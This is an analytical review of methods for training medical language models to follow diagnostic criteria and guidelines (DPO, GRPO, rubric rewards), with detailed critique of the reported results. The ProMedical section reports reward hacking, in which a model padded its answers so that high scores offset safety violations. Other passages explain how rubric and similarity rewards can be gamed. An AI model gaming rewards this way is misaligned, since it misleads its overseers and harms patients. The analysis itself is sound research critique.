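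The instructions to GPT-4 Turbo also required each dialogue to end with a specific diagnosis. This requirement discourages concluding that the evidence is insufficient, which is a central part of following diagnostic criteria. In one published dialogue, though, the doctor is more careful, telling a 66-year-old man that an adrenal tumour can't be ruled out and asking for hormone tests.

### How direct preference optimisation works

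Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned models on these dialogues, then trained them further with direct preference optimisation (DPO). Each DPO training example has a context x (the dialogue so far), a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l. DPO uses two copies of the model. The reference copy, π_ref, is the model after supervised fine-tuning and stays fixed. The other copy, π_θ, starts out identical, and training adjusts its parameters, θ. For either copy, π(y | x) is the probability of answer y in context x.

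r(x, y) = β × ln[π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

loss = −ln σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

The value r is positive if the answer has become more likely since DPO began and negative if less likely, and β controls its scale. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The program averages the loss over all the pairs.

This calculation is for a patient with a single A1C result of 7.0%, using invented probabilities and β = 0.1.

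| Answer | ln π_ref | ln π_θ | Change | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the A1C (preferred) | −20 | −16 | +4 | 0.4 |
| Diagnose diabetes (rejected) | −18 | −24 | −6 | −0.6 |

The difference between the two values of r is 1.0, so the loss is −ln σ(1.0), or 0.31. At the start of DPO, both values were 0 and the loss was ln 2, or 0.69. The reference copy gave the wrong answer about seven times the probability of the right one, but after training the model gives the right answer the higher probability.

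The loss doesn't include the diabetes criteria, so a model could lower it by checking for a second abnormal result, but also by avoiding the word "diabetes" or recommending more tests for everyone. Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), who study medical models that interpret images, raise the related problem that DPO reduces the comparison to one number for each whole answer, although clinical correctness often depends on a few phrases, such as the one stating which side of the body is affected.

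### Making the rejected answers

To avoid paying people to write or label bad answers, Wang and colleagues first used the doctor's line from the dialogue as the preferred answer and the fine-tuned model's own attempt as the rejected one. But the model's attempt may be just as good. If the doctor asks whether the pain is constant and the model generates a question about whether anything makes it worse, training makes that reasonable question less likely.

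RuleAlign chooses the rejected answers more carefully. It samples several answers from the fine-tuned model and keeps the one least similar to the preferred answer, provided the similarity is below a threshold. It measures similarity with BLEU, which counts shared sequences of words. RuleAlign also creates rejected answers that break the order of the consultation, by repeating an earlier line or using the doctor's next line too soon.

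By the formula, the loss approaches ln 2 when the two answers nearly match, because the two values of r cancel. Wang and colleagues write that it approaches zero. The model does learn very little from such pairs, though, since any change that makes one answer more likely does the same for the other.

This table shows BLEU scores for the doctor's next line in the test dialogues, where higher scores mean more overlap with the reference.

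| Base model | Supervised fine-tuning | Plain DPO | RuleAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2-7B | 20.07 | 18.78 | 19.87 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 11.43 | 18.14 | 19.48 |
| Huatuo-II-7B (medical) | 20.18 | 18.33 | 20.26 |

Plain DPO did worse than supervised fine-tuning on two of the three models. It helped Qwen, but Qwen's answers after supervised fine-tuning were about five times as long as the references, and DPO brought them back to the right length. RuleAlign beat plain DPO on all three models but hardly differed from supervised fine-tuning on Baichuan2 and Huatuo-II.

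Text overlap is weak evidence that a model follows a rule. "Have you had an ultrasound?" and "Has anyone scanned your kidneys?" ask for much the same information but share few words. Adding "not" to a diagnosis reverses it but barely changes the overlap score. Tziakouri and Menolascina (2025) note in *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Reasoning* that measures like BLEU miss meaning. RuleAlign also uses BLEU to select rejected answers, so models are trained to avoid low-BLEU answers and then get higher test scores for doing so.

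A more direct test used 44 simulated patients, whom the models had to question before making a diagnosis.

| Measure | Untrained | Supervised fine-tuning | Plain DPO | RuleAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness of information | 6.04 | 15.14 | 15.72 | 17.32 |
| Suitability of tests requested | 9.30 | 26.43 | 25.36 | 29.29 |
| Logic of the diagnosis | 22.72 | 20.45 | 31.82 | 31.82 |

RuleAlign improved the questions and test requests a little. The diagnosis scores would correspond to 10, 9, 14 and 14 of the 44 patients, so choosing the rejected answers more carefully did not improve diagnosis over plain DPO. With so few patients, even the difference between 9 and 14 could be due to chance.

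A later paper, *Alfa* (2025), describes 80,000 cleaner pairs of follow-up questions, in which the two questions differ in one chosen attribute, such as clarity or relevance. Models trained on these pairs made 56.6% fewer diagnostic errors than leading instruction-tuned models on a test from the same project. The same approach could suit diagnostic criteria, using pairs of answers that differ only in their judgement on one criterion.

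### A simple rule with and without DPO

Preference pairs may be unnecessary when the rule is simple and the labels are clear. *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine by Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Savage, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with training on preference pairs across several tasks. One task was to identify patients with a urinary tract infection, defined as white blood cells in the urine (pyuria) together with lower urinary tract symptoms. This definition resembles a small set of diagnostic criteria with two required conditions.

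In each cell of this table, the first result is for Llama 3 8B and the second for Mistral 7B.

| Task | Untrained | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urinary infection rule (F1) | 0.63, 0.73 | 0.98, 0.97 | 0.95, 0.97 |
| Open-ended exam questions (accuracy) | 7%, 22% | 28%, 33% | 36%, 40% |
| Choosing who should answer a patient's message (F1) | 0.55, 0.49 | 0.58, 0.52 | 0.74, 0.66 |

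Supervised fine-tuning on 300 examples almost solved the rule-based task, and DPO added nothing. DPO helped with exam questions and especially with patient messages, where the criteria were more abstract, but it took two to three times as much computing. Savage and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that supervised fine-tuning strengthens simple word associations, while DPO produces deeper comprehension because the model also learns from wrong answers.

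The infection task was also easier than it looked. GPT-4 wrote the cases, half with urinary symptoms and half without, and physicians then edited them. Every case had pyuria, so a model could ignore that condition and look only for symptoms. A better test would include patients with symptoms but no pyuria, and patients with no urine test.

### MedFound's preference stage

MedFound, a diagnostic model with 176 billion parameters, was trained in several stages, the last of which used preference learning and was meant to align the model with standard clinical practice. According to *A generalist medical language model for disease diagnosis assistance* (2025), its developers first pretrained it on medical text and hospital records. They then fine-tuned it on diagnostic reasoning through self-bootstrapping, in which a model learns from reasoning it has generated. The project's code repository,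 *medfound*, includes a pipeline for preparing data for direct preference optimization (DPO).

The developers report that MedFound outperformed other models across eight specialties, on both common and rare diseases, and that the key parts of its training contributed to this. However, standard clinical practice is a broader target than diagnostic criteria, and greater accuracy does not show that MedFound checks a record against those criteria.

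### Rewards for choosing the right scan

DPO usually trains a model on a fixed set of preference pairs. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, has the model generate several answers to the same question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

Tziakouri and Menolascina used GRPO to train a model on the American College of Radiology's Appropriateness Criteria, which rate how well an imaging test suits a patient with a particular problem, such as a mammogram for breast pain. These are not diagnostic criteria, since the rating does not establish a diagnosis, though the scan may later provide evidence for one.

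The researchers extracted about 1,800 entries from 30 of the 257 topics. Each entry contained a condition, a more specific clinical situation, an imaging procedure, a rating ("usually appropriate", "may be appropriate" or "usually not appropriate") and the experts' justification. A language model condensed the justifications into short factual claims under human supervision. The researchers used 70% of the entries for training and the rest for testing, so the main test used new entries about conditions that appeared in training. They kept four other conditions out of training for a separate test.

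The model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, wrote six answers to each question. This example shows four answers, with invented scores. An answer gets 1 point for the correct format and up to 1 more for a correct rating, depending on the reasoning.

| Answer | Format | Rating and reasoning | Reward | Difference from mean (1.1) | Difference ÷ standard deviation (0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
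| Right rating, good reasoning | 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 | +0.7 | +1.00 |
| Right rating, weaker reasoning | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | +0.5 | +0.71 |
| Wrong rating, good reasoning | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | −0.1 | −0.14 |
| Wrong rating, wrong format | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.1 | −1.57 |

The last column shows the group-relative advantage in its usual form, though some versions of GRPO skip the final division. Training makes the first two answers more likely and the last two less likely. If all four had received the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from their scores.

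GRPO adjusts the model to increase this quantity:

objective = average of min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − β × KL

A is an answer's advantage, and ρ is the answer's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, which limits how far one update can push the model. KL measures how far the model has moved from a frozen reference copy, and β sets the strength of the penalty for that movement. The equation in Tziakouri and Menolascina has the raw reward in place of A, which appears to be a slip because their text describes advantages relative to the group mean.

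They trained four versions of the model:

- **Baseline** earned one reward for the correct rating and another for the correct format.
- **Citations** earned the same rewards, but its prompts also contained summaries of the studies cited in the criteria.
- **LLM Eval** had the summaries and a third reward, from a small language model that compared its reasoning with the experts' justification.
- **MedReason-Embed** had the summaries, the format reward and a joint reward for the rating and the reasoning.

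The joint reward is:

R = 1[correct rating] × (1/N) × Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(gᵢ, mⱼ)

The first factor is 1 if the rating is correct and 0 if it is wrong. N is the number of claims in the experts' justification. A program converts each expert claim into a list of numbers, gᵢ, and each of the model's sentences into another, mⱼ. The cosine similarity of two lists, cos, is close to 1 if the sentences have similar meanings. The program finds the model's closest sentence for each expert claim and averages the similarities. If the experts made two claims, with best matches of 0.9 and 0.7, the reward is 0.8 if the rating is correct and 0 otherwise.

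| Model | Macro F1 | Weighted F1 | Reasoning score (out of 10) | Relative training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 33.5% | 37.1% | 5.64 | 1.0 |
| Citations | 45.6% | 56.6% | 7.28 | 1.2 |
| LLM Eval | 52.7% | 65.6% | 7.57 | 1.8 |
| MedReason-Embed | 51.6% | 65.6% | 7.67 | 1.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 36.7% | 56.2% | | |
| Llama 3.1 405B, not fine-tuned | 47.0% | 53.7% | | |

Macro F1 gives the three ratings equal weight, while weighted F1 gives more weight to common ones. About 64% of the entries are "usually not appropriate", so a program that always gave that rating would have a macro F1 of about 26% and a weighted F1 of about 50%. The Baseline model scored a lower weighted F1 than that program would.

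MedReason-Embed's macro F1 was 18 points higher than the Baseline's. About 12 of those points came from adding the study summaries as evidence and 6 from the joint reward. The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is harder to interpret, because that model learned to give ratings without reasoning.

A model can also earn the joint reward without a valid argument. The program scores only the closest match to each expert claim, so extra sentences cannot lower the score, even if they are false. Two sentences that differ only by the word "not" can be rated as highly similar. A guess of "usually not appropriate" will often be right. Tziakouri and Menolascina acknowledge that both of their reasoning rewards may miss logical errors.

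### ProMedical's safety veto

Rubrics let researchers reward an answer for several qualities at once. In *ProMedical*, Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3 Pro to write a rubric for each of about 50,000 medical questions. Medical professionals corrected samples of these rubrics in batches of 500, and the corrected rubrics served as examples for the next round. Experts eventually accepted 96.4% of the rubrics they checked.

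Each rubric produces three scores. S₁ is the weighted share of essential points that the answer covers. S₂ counts bonus qualities, such as empathy and logical coherence. S₃ counts serious safety violations, such as harmful advice. The reward combines them:

reward = clip(S₁ + αS₂, 0, 1 + β) − λS₃

α sets the value of a bonus, and the maximum reward before penalties is 1 + β. The penalty λ is at least 1 + β, so one violation cancels any reward the answer has received. For example, with α = 0.1, β = 0.2 and λ = 1.2, an answer with S₁ = 0.9 and two bonuses gets a reward of 1.1. One violation reduces this to −0.1, which is lower than the reward for a safe answer that covers almost nothing.

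Geng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model to judge answers against each rubric item separately, then used it to train Qwen3-8B with GRPO. When they tried a milder safety penalty, the trained model sometimes wrote excessively long answers that earned enough points elsewhere to offset a safety violation. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score is supposed to measure.

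The abstract reports gains of 22.3% in overall accuracy and 21.7% in safety from GRPO training. These figures match a different comparison in the paper, in which the reward model and untrained Qwen3-8B judged other models' answers. The reward model was right 86.55% of the time overall, compared with 64.30% for Qwen3-8B, and 87.39% of the time on safety, compared with 65.64%. These results show that training produced a better judge, but not how much the trained model's own answers improved.

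The paper also reports that GRPO outperformed DPO by 76.39 to 72.05 overall. But the three component scores for the GRPO model (90.85, 92.80 and 90.26) are identical to scores for the reward model elsewhere in the paper, so it is unclear what this comparison measured.

One of the published cases shows how a rubric can differ from diagnostic criteria. A 35-year-old woman has had severe abdominal pain for two days, with vomiting and elevated levels of the pancreatic enzymes amylase and lipase. An answer that she "most likely" has acute pancreatitis is acceptable under the rubric, but another answer is vetoed as an unauthorised diagnosis because it states that the enzymes "confirm the diagnosis".

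Under the widely used revised Atlanta criteria, acute pancreatitis requires at least two of three findings: typical abdominal pain, amylase or lipase at least three times the upper limit of normal, and characteristic signs on a scan. The case describes the enzymes only as elevated. If they were at least three times the limit and the pain was typical, the diagnosis would be established and the vetoed answer's conclusion would be right. If they were only slightly raised, the cautious answer would be better. A model can satisfy this part of the rubric by always writing "most likely", without considering the enzyme levels.

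### ClinAlign's reusable principles

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClinAlign*, involved physicians more closely in writing the rubrics. They collected 7,034 real health questions, each with two answers, and asked three physicians to choose the better answer. All three agreed on only 55.2% of the questions. GPT-5.1 then drafted a rubric based on the majority's choice. One physician revised the rubric and another checked the changes. If they disagreed, they repeated the process. In total, 111 physicians spent about 632 hours on the project.

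The researchers condensed the rubrics into 119 reusable principles, organised by urgency, uncertainty, the user's expertise and the type of task. The uncertainty category overlaps with criterion-following. It separates questions that contain enough information from those where the user could supply what is missing and those that require an examination or test. In the last case, the answer should explain its limits, avoid a definitive diagnosis and suggest a safe way to find out more. GPT-5.1 used the principles to write rubrics for 16,872 more questions.

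Lyu and colleagues first tried supervised fine-tuning on answers that GPT-5.1 had written to satisfy physicians' rubrics. Scores on the training questions rose from 41.3% to about 52%, but scores on new questions showed no lasting improvement. They then used GRPO, with Qwen3-32B grading eight answers to each question. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

| Rubrics used for training | HealthBench Hard | Medical safety and ethics | Medical reasoning | Creative writing |
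|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 66.1 | 39.2 | 13.2 |
| Drafted by GPT-5.1 | 21.2 | 85.3 | 39.2 | 50.5 |
| Revised by physicians | 22.9 | 81.7 | 46.1 | 55.3 |
| Based on principles | 24.4 | 80.7 | 42.2 | 51.0 |
| Based on principles, with more questions | 27.2 | 87.2 | 44.7 | 61.3 |

HealthBench Hard is the difficult part of a benchmark that uses rubrics to grade answers to health questions. The unrevised drafts raised the score by 16 points, and the physicians' revisions added another 1.7. The revisions made a larger difference to medical reasoning, which the drafts had not improved.

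Creative writing improved more than any medical score, so the model must have learned general skills from the rubrics, such as following a request and organising an answer. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the training mainly makes answers more helpful and safer, and has little effect on the depth of problem solving.

The grader, Qwen3-32B, is another weakness because it disagreed with GPT-4.1 on 12.4% of 11,446 rubric judgements. A model trained on its scores could learn to use phrases the grader tends to accept, such as a general warning that information is limited, without working out which finding is missing.

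### When caution conflicts with the criteria

An answer that scores well on a rubric may still be wrong under the diagnostic criteria. Suppose a rubric rewards answers that avoid a definitive diagnosis and suggest another test. This table shows how that rubric applies to two patients with possible diabetes, one with A1C results of 7.0% and 6.8% and the other with only the 7.0% result.

| Answer | Two abnormal results | One abnormal result |
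|---|---|---|
| "Diabetes is established." | right under the criteria, fails the rubric | wrong under the criteria, fails the rubric |
| "Diabetes is likely. Repeat the A1C." | wrong under the criteria, passes the rubric | right under the criteria, passes the rubric |

A model that always gave the second answer would get full marks under the rubric but would be wrong about the first patient. Writing a separate rubric for each patient could avoid this, but only if the rubric's author had checked the criteria correctly.

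Another solution is to score the two records together. The model would earn a reward only if it confirmed diabetes in the first patient and asked for a repeat test in the second, much as SUP-MIMIC gave credit only for getting both patients in a pair right. Researchers could build such pairs from Zhou and colleagues' notes by keeping both the original and the masked version of each note. Also rewarding the model for correctly marking each criterion as met, unmet or undocumented would make it harder to succeed by guessing.

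## Results on diseases and guidelines absent from training

Only a few studies have directly tested whether the training carries over, by keeping whole diseases, conditions or guidelines out of the fine-tuning data. They differ in what was new, how much help the model had, and whether they also tested the original model on the same cases. Without that comparison, it is impossible to tell how much the training contributed.

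### Six new diseases and a second hospital

Zhou and colleagues tested the four ConfiDx models on 409 notes about six diseases with no cases in the fine-tuning data. The test notes came from the same Boston hospital and the same three specialties as the training notes, and 204 of the 409 had evidence removed. The researchers attribute the results to what the models had already learned about the diseases and their criteria.

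A separate test used notes from a different hospital on diseases included in training. The 908 notes came from the University of Minnesota and covered 11 of the 12 trained diseases, all except acute liver failure, with at most 100 notes per disease.

| Measure after training | Trained diseases, Boston | Trained diseases, Minnesota | Unseen diseases, Boston |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes in the test | 4,874 | 908 | 409 |
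| Gain in diagnostic accuracy | at least 0.13 | 0.162 to 0.186 | 0.06 to 0.09 |
| Share of incomplete notes recognised | 0.594 to 0.658 | 0.497 on average | 0.471 on average |
| F1 for recognising incomplete notes | 0.644 to 0.709 | 0.569 on average | 0.497 on average |
| Share of missing evidence explained correctly | 0.214 to 0.245 | 0.162 on average | 0.142 to 0.187 |

The first and last figures for diagnostic accuracy are calculated from the relative improvements that Zhou and colleagues report.

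Diagnosis got only slightly worse at a new hospital, but it worsened more on new diseases. Accuracy on the unseen diseases was between about 0.19 and 0.23 before training and between 0.263 and 0.294 afterwards, a gain of about 24 to 36 correct diagnoses out of 409. This gain is at most about two-thirds of the gain on the trained diseases, and the models still got more than 70% of the notes wrong. Still, some improvement was not guaranteed, because a model trained to name twelve diseases might have kept naming only those twelve.

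The differences between the four models could be due to chance. A standard calculation for 409 notes gives a 95% margin of error of about ±0.04, which is larger than the gap between the best and worst models.

### False alarms on complete notes

The strongest apparent evidence of transfer is that the models recognised 0.471 of the incomplete notes about unseen diseases after training, up from 0.046 before. Zhou and colleagues call this a substantial advance. But recall alone can't show that a model is checking anything, because a model that flags more notes of every kind will also catch more of the incomplete ones.

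The F1 makes it possible to work out how many complete notes the models flagged by mistake:

- Incomplete notes flagged: 0.471 × 204 = 96, which leaves 108 missed.
- F1 = 2 × 96 / (2 × 96 + false alarms + 108) = 0.497, so there were about 86 false alarms.
- There were 205 complete notes, and 86 / 205 = 42%.

The same calculation for the other two tests gives the results below. For the trained diseases, it assumes that the models with the highest and lowest recall also had the highest and lowest F1.

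| Test | Incomplete notes flagged | Complete notes flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained diseases, Boston | 59% to 66% | 25% to 20% | 34 to 46 points |
| Trained diseases, Minnesota | 50% | 25% | 25 points |
| Unseen diseases, Boston | 47% | 42% | 5 points |

On unseen diseases, the trained models output "insufficient information" almost as often when the evidence was complete as when it was incomplete. For a single model tested on 409 notes, a difference of five points could easily be chance. The untrained models flagged only about 5% of the notes of either kind, so training made the models much more likely to flag notes on new diseases without making them much better at identifying which notes lacked evidence. Flagging every note would have given a higher F1 (0.67).

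These estimates come from averages over four models, and individual models may have done better or worse. The three sets of notes also differ in their mix of diseases, which could explain part of the decline. The mix is unlikely to explain all of it, since the models separated complete from incomplete notes fairly well at a hospital whose notes were shorter and written differently.

Explanations of missing evidence held up better. For DeepSeek-R1-70B, the best model on this measure in both tests, the share of missing evidence explained correctly fell by about a quarter, from 0.245 on trained diseases to 0.187 on unseen ones. This is the most encouraging of the ConfiDx results on new diseases, because a model can't name the right missing finding simply by marking every case as uncertain. But the measure counts only evidence that was really missing, so it doesn't penalise a model for inventing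 gaps in a complete note, which these models must often have done.

The average for this measure is uncertain. The published paper gives 0.142 as both the average over the four models and the lowest of the four scores, as does the earlier preprint by Zhou and colleagues. Both can't be right when the highest score is 0.187. If the lowest and highest scores are correct, the average must lie between 0.153 and 0.176.

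### Doctors working with ConfiDx on unseen diseases

Zhou and colleagues also used 200 of the unseen-disease notes to test whether a trained model could help specialists. Two doctors with internet access, one from hepatology and one from emergency medicine, agreed on a diagnosis for each note. The researchers then gave the doctors' diagnosis to the LLaMA version of ConfiDx, showed the doctors its answer, and let them revise their own. A second group, from cardiology, also took part.

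The doctors did better than the model alone on all four tasks. With the model's help, the first group improved by 10.7% at recognising incomplete evidence, 14.6% at explaining the evidence for a diagnosis and 26.3% at explaining what evidence was missing, but their diagnoses hardly improved.

| Doctors' first diagnosis | Model agreed | Model disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (162 notes) | 148 | 14 |
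| Wrong (38 notes) | 10 | 28 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model used the doctors' diagnosis as a reference and did not just copy it. The counts support this conclusion, since the model rejected most of the wrong diagnoses. Two-thirds of its disagreements (28 of 42) were with a wrong diagnosis, so a disagreement was a useful warning even if it seldom led the doctors to the right answer.

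The model agreed with 148 correct diagnoses, but on its own it diagnosed fewer than three in ten of the unseen-disease notes correctly. Most of these agreements must therefore have depended on being given the answer, which makes them weaker evidence of its own diagnostic ability. The experiment also had no group of doctors who reconsidered the notes without help, or who worked with the untrained LLaMA model. Some of the improvement might have come from reconsidering the note, or from a list of things to check that any capable model could have provided.

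### Imaging recommendations for four new conditions

Unlike ConfiDx, the radiology study compared models trained by supervised fine-tuning and by reinforcement learning on the same test. Tziakouri and Menolascina kept four conditions out of training: ovarian cancer screening, seizures and epilepsy, chronic elbow pain, and thoracic back pain. The new set was about half the size of the main test, so it had roughly 270 entries.

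The researchers chose the four conditions for their clinical relevance and low similarity to the training conditions. However, two of them closely resemble conditions in the training set, which included acute elbow and forearm pain, low back pain and back pain in children. A model that had learned when a scan is appropriate for low back pain would have an advantage with pain higher up the spine.

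Each cell gives macro F1 first and weighted F1 second.

| Model | Trained conditions | Unseen conditions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (rewards for rating and format) | 33.5%, 37.1% | 31.0%, 34.5% | −2.5, −2.6 |
| Citations (study summaries added) | 45.6%, 56.6% | 40.5%, 53.0% | −5.1, −3.6 |
| LLM Eval (reasoning scored by a model) | 52.7%, 65.6% | 46.6%, 63.6% | −6.1, −2.0 |
| MedReason-Embed (joint reward) | 51.6%, 65.6% | 44.5%, 63.3% | −7.1, −2.3 |
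| Supervised fine-tuning | 36.7%, 56.2% | 43.3%, 65.1% | +6.6, +8.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, not fine-tuned | 47.0%, 53.7% | 51.7%, 60.0% | +4.7, +6.3 |

The four models trained with reinforcement learning all lost a few points on the new conditions, and their order stayed nearly the same. Tziakouri and Menolascina take this as a sign that the training may generalise. The two models rewarded for reasoning kept most of their macro F1 lead over the Baseline, about 81% for LLM Eval and 75% for MedReason-Embed. But the researchers did not test the original 8-billion-parameter Llama, so the total gain from training is unknown for these conditions.

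The 405-billion-parameter model helps gauge difficulty because it was not fine-tuned on either set of conditions. It scored higher on the unseen conditions, so they were probably easier or had a mix of ratings that raised scores. The other models' small losses therefore understate how much they depended on familiar conditions. By macro F1, LLM Eval was 5.7 points ahead of the large model on trained conditions and 5.1 points behind it on unseen ones. By weighted F1, it stayed ahead, but its lead shrank from 11.9 points to 3.6.

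These scores also depended on prompts that summarized the studies the College's experts had cited for each condition. A new condition would not normally come with such a list. When the researchers instead used studies that their own system had found in PubMed, macro F1 changed little, but weighted F1 fell to 54.9% for LLM Eval and 55.0% for MedReason-Embed. The PubMed test is closer to the intended use, recommending scans for conditions the College has not covered.

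### The dispute over supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Many researchers expect reinforcement learning (RL) to transfer better than supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They usually cite Chu and colleagues (2025), who compared training methods for general models in a paper whose title includes the claim "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes". Tziakouri and Menolascina agree, arguing that SFT encourages reasoning only implicitly and so leads models to learn shortcuts. They cite two studies of medical image questions in which models trained with RL did well on unfamiliar material.

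The results on the four new conditions don't clearly favour reinforcement learning. The supervised model had the highest weighted F1 of all six models, and the untrained 405-billion-parameter model had the highest macro F1. The two models with reasoning rewards scored 3.3 and 1.2 points higher than the supervised model on macro F1, but 1.5 and 1.8 points lower on weighted F1. These differences are all too small to rely on, given about 270 entries from four conditions.

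Tziakouri and Menolascina say that the supervised model generalised poorly because it still chose "usually not appropriate" too often. Choosing that rating so often may well have raised its weighted F1. If three-quarters of the new entries had that rating, for example, a program that always chose it would have a weighted F1 of 64%. But with three ratings, that program's macro F1 could not exceed 33.3%. The supervised model reached 43.3%, so it must have recognised some of the cases where a scan was suitable, and it did so better than on the conditions it had trained on.

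The comparison is also uneven because the supervised model never learned from the experts' justifications. It is fairer to compare it with the two models rewarded only for the rating and the format, and it beat both of them on both measures. The reasoning models' advantage may therefore come from the experts' reasoning and not from the training method. Supervised fine-tuning on the written justifications would have tested this.

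Other studies support reinforcement learning more strongly, though none tests new diseases separately. In ClinAlign, only reinforcement learning brought a lasting improvement on new questions, which is close to the pattern that Chu and colleagues' title describes.

Shen and colleagues compared the two methods on benchmarks whose questions they had not used in training. The gains over Qwen3.5-9B, in percentage points, were as follows.

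| Training on guideline programs | MedCaseReasoning | MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only (factual and counterfactual questions) | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| Reinforcement learning only (factual questions) | 6.2 | 3.7 |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 8.7 | 6.9 |

Reinforcement learning clearly outperformed the other training stage on published cases, but only barely on exam questions. It also had more computing time in the full training recipe, about 33 hours compared with 16 on the same eight processors. Using both stages improved results by close to the sum of their separate gains, which suggests that the model learns different things from each and that using only one may be a mistake.

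*Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning* (2026) introduces GUIDER, which trains a model to produce a decision flow, a route through the decisions in a guideline, along with its answer. Reinforcement learning rewards reasoning that fits one of several plausible flows, but only if the final answer is correct. At test time, the model received only the patient's case. In two model families, GUIDER improved accuracy and adherence to guidelines more than supervised training on the flows did. The improvement extended to clinical benchmarks outside its training domain.

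This supports the view that rewards add something imitation lacks, but not the stronger view that reinforcement learning generalises by itself, because GUIDER also trains the model on reference flows throughout. Its developers added this training because the original model knew too little about the guidelines to discover good flows. The training data came mainly from cancer guidelines, and language models judged several of the results.

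The ConfiDx results only partly fit the slogan. The models had only supervised fine-tuning, yet they became better at diagnosing six new diseases, which they could not have done by merely memorising their training notes. But they could barely tell complete from incomplete notes about those diseases, as the slogan would predict. The intensive-care models of Staniek and colleagues, also trained by supervised fine-tuning, kept their arithmetic consistent on new disease codes, but those codes closely resembled the old ones. A decisive experiment would train copies of one model with each method, using the same notes, explanations and computing time, and test them on diseases absent from the training of both.

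### New guidelines with the text supplied

Most of the tests above required models to remember the relevant medical rules. Shen and colleagues instead tested whether training helps a model apply a guideline it is reading for the first time. They gave the models relevant passages from guidelines excluded from all stages of MedGuideX's training, along with complete patient information.

The test had 100 groups of three cases. Each group had an original case and two variants that changed the same fact about the patient, but only one of the variants changed the correct action. Under the kidney referral rule from the earlier example, the 70-year-old patient should still be referred if the age is changed to 75, but not if it is changed to 60. The models answered each version without seeing the other two.

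The comparison included Qwen3.5-9B without guideline training and "Direct QA", the version trained on answers that GPT-5.4 wrote without running the programs.

| Correct answers | Qwen3.5-9B | Direct QA | MedGuideX-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case (of 100) | 66 | 72 | 74 |
| Action should stay the same (of 100) | 61 | 67 | 70 |
| Action should change (of 100) | 49 | 54 | 61 |
| All cases (of 300) | 176 | 193 | 205 |
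| Original and unchanged action both right (of 100) | 47 | 52 | 59 |
| Original and changed action both right (of 100) | 35 | 41 | 51 |

MedGuideX got 68.3% of the cases right, compared with 58.7% for the untrained model. The last row is the most informative, because a model can get the original case right by matching it to a typical patient, but has to apply the rule to answer correctly when one altered fact changes the outcome. Of the original cases that each model answered correctly, MedGuideX also got the altered version right in 69%, Direct QA in 57% and the untrained model in 53%.

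Direct QA accounted for 17 of MedGuideX's 29 additional correct answers, so more than half of the gain came from practice on guideline questions, without programs. The other 12 favour the programs, but 12 out of 300 is a small difference, especially as the three cases in each group are closely related. The programs helped most where the action had to change, perhaps because the counterfactual questions in the training data included only such changes. But MedGuideX's score also rose on cases where the action should stay the same, so it didn't simply learn to change its answer whenever a fact changed.

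A correct action can rest on faulty reasoning, so Shen and colleagues had two language models check whether each answer identified the decisive facts and applied the right rule.

| Answers with a correct action and valid reasoning | Qwen3.5-9B | Direct QA | MedGuideX-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged by GPT-5.4 mini | 51.8% | 55.3% | 58.9% |
| Judged by GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.2% | 55.7% | 60.1% |

Training increased the number of both correct and well-reasoned answers, but it did not make a correct answer more trustworthy. For all three models, about 86% to 88% of the correct actions had valid reasoning.

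The weak point of this test is its answer key, because GPT-6.1 Sol wrote both the cases and the reference actions, which Shen and colleagues used directly for scoring. They acknowledge that the test measures agreement with that model. A medical expert reviewed 50 of its pass-or-fail verdicts on the written reasoning and agreed with 47, but this review did not cover the reference actions. Some answers marked wrong may therefore have followed the guideline correctly. OpenAI models also produced the training answers, so MedGuideX might agree with the key partly because it had learned a similar way of reading guidelines. Direct QA had the same kind of teacher, so comparing it with MedGuideX is more reliable than comparing either with the untrained model.

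The held-out guidelines were new documents, but they may have covered diseases seen in training. A model could have trained on one organisation's advice about pneumonia and been tested on another's. The cases included all the necessary patient facts, so the models never had to say that the evidence was insufficient. The researchers changed the patient but never the rule, so a model that already knew a guideline's usual advice from pretraining could sometimes answer without reading the passage.

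### Rare diseases and other hospitals

MedFound's developers ran a broader test of transfer, covering common diseases, rare diseases and outside data. *A generalist medical language model for disease diagnosis assistance* reports that MedFound outperformed the comparison models on all three. The outside data, like the Minnesota notes, test a change of setting. The results on rare diseases are harder to interpret, because a disease with few cases in the training data is different from one with none. The developers describe these diseases as the long tail of the distribution, which doesn't show how many were in the hospital records used to train MedFound.

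*DxDirector*, a paper from a different team, reports a less favorable result. It describes a model designed to direct the whole diagnostic process and tests several models on RareArena, a collection of 22,901 cases covering 4,597 rare diseases.

| Model | Correct diagnoses on RareArena |
|---|---|
| DxDirector-7B | 36.23% |
| o3-mini | 32.96% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) | 32.07% |
| o1-preview | 30.20% |
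| GPT-4o | 24.07% |
| MedFound (176 billion parameters) | 23.98% |

MedFound did about as well as GPT-4o, a general model, and clearly worse than general models trained to reason at length. The paper attributes the differences among the general models to reasoning ability, on the grounds that their medical knowledge is comparable. If that is right, the ability to combine sparse clues matters more for diagnosing rare diseases than medical training does.

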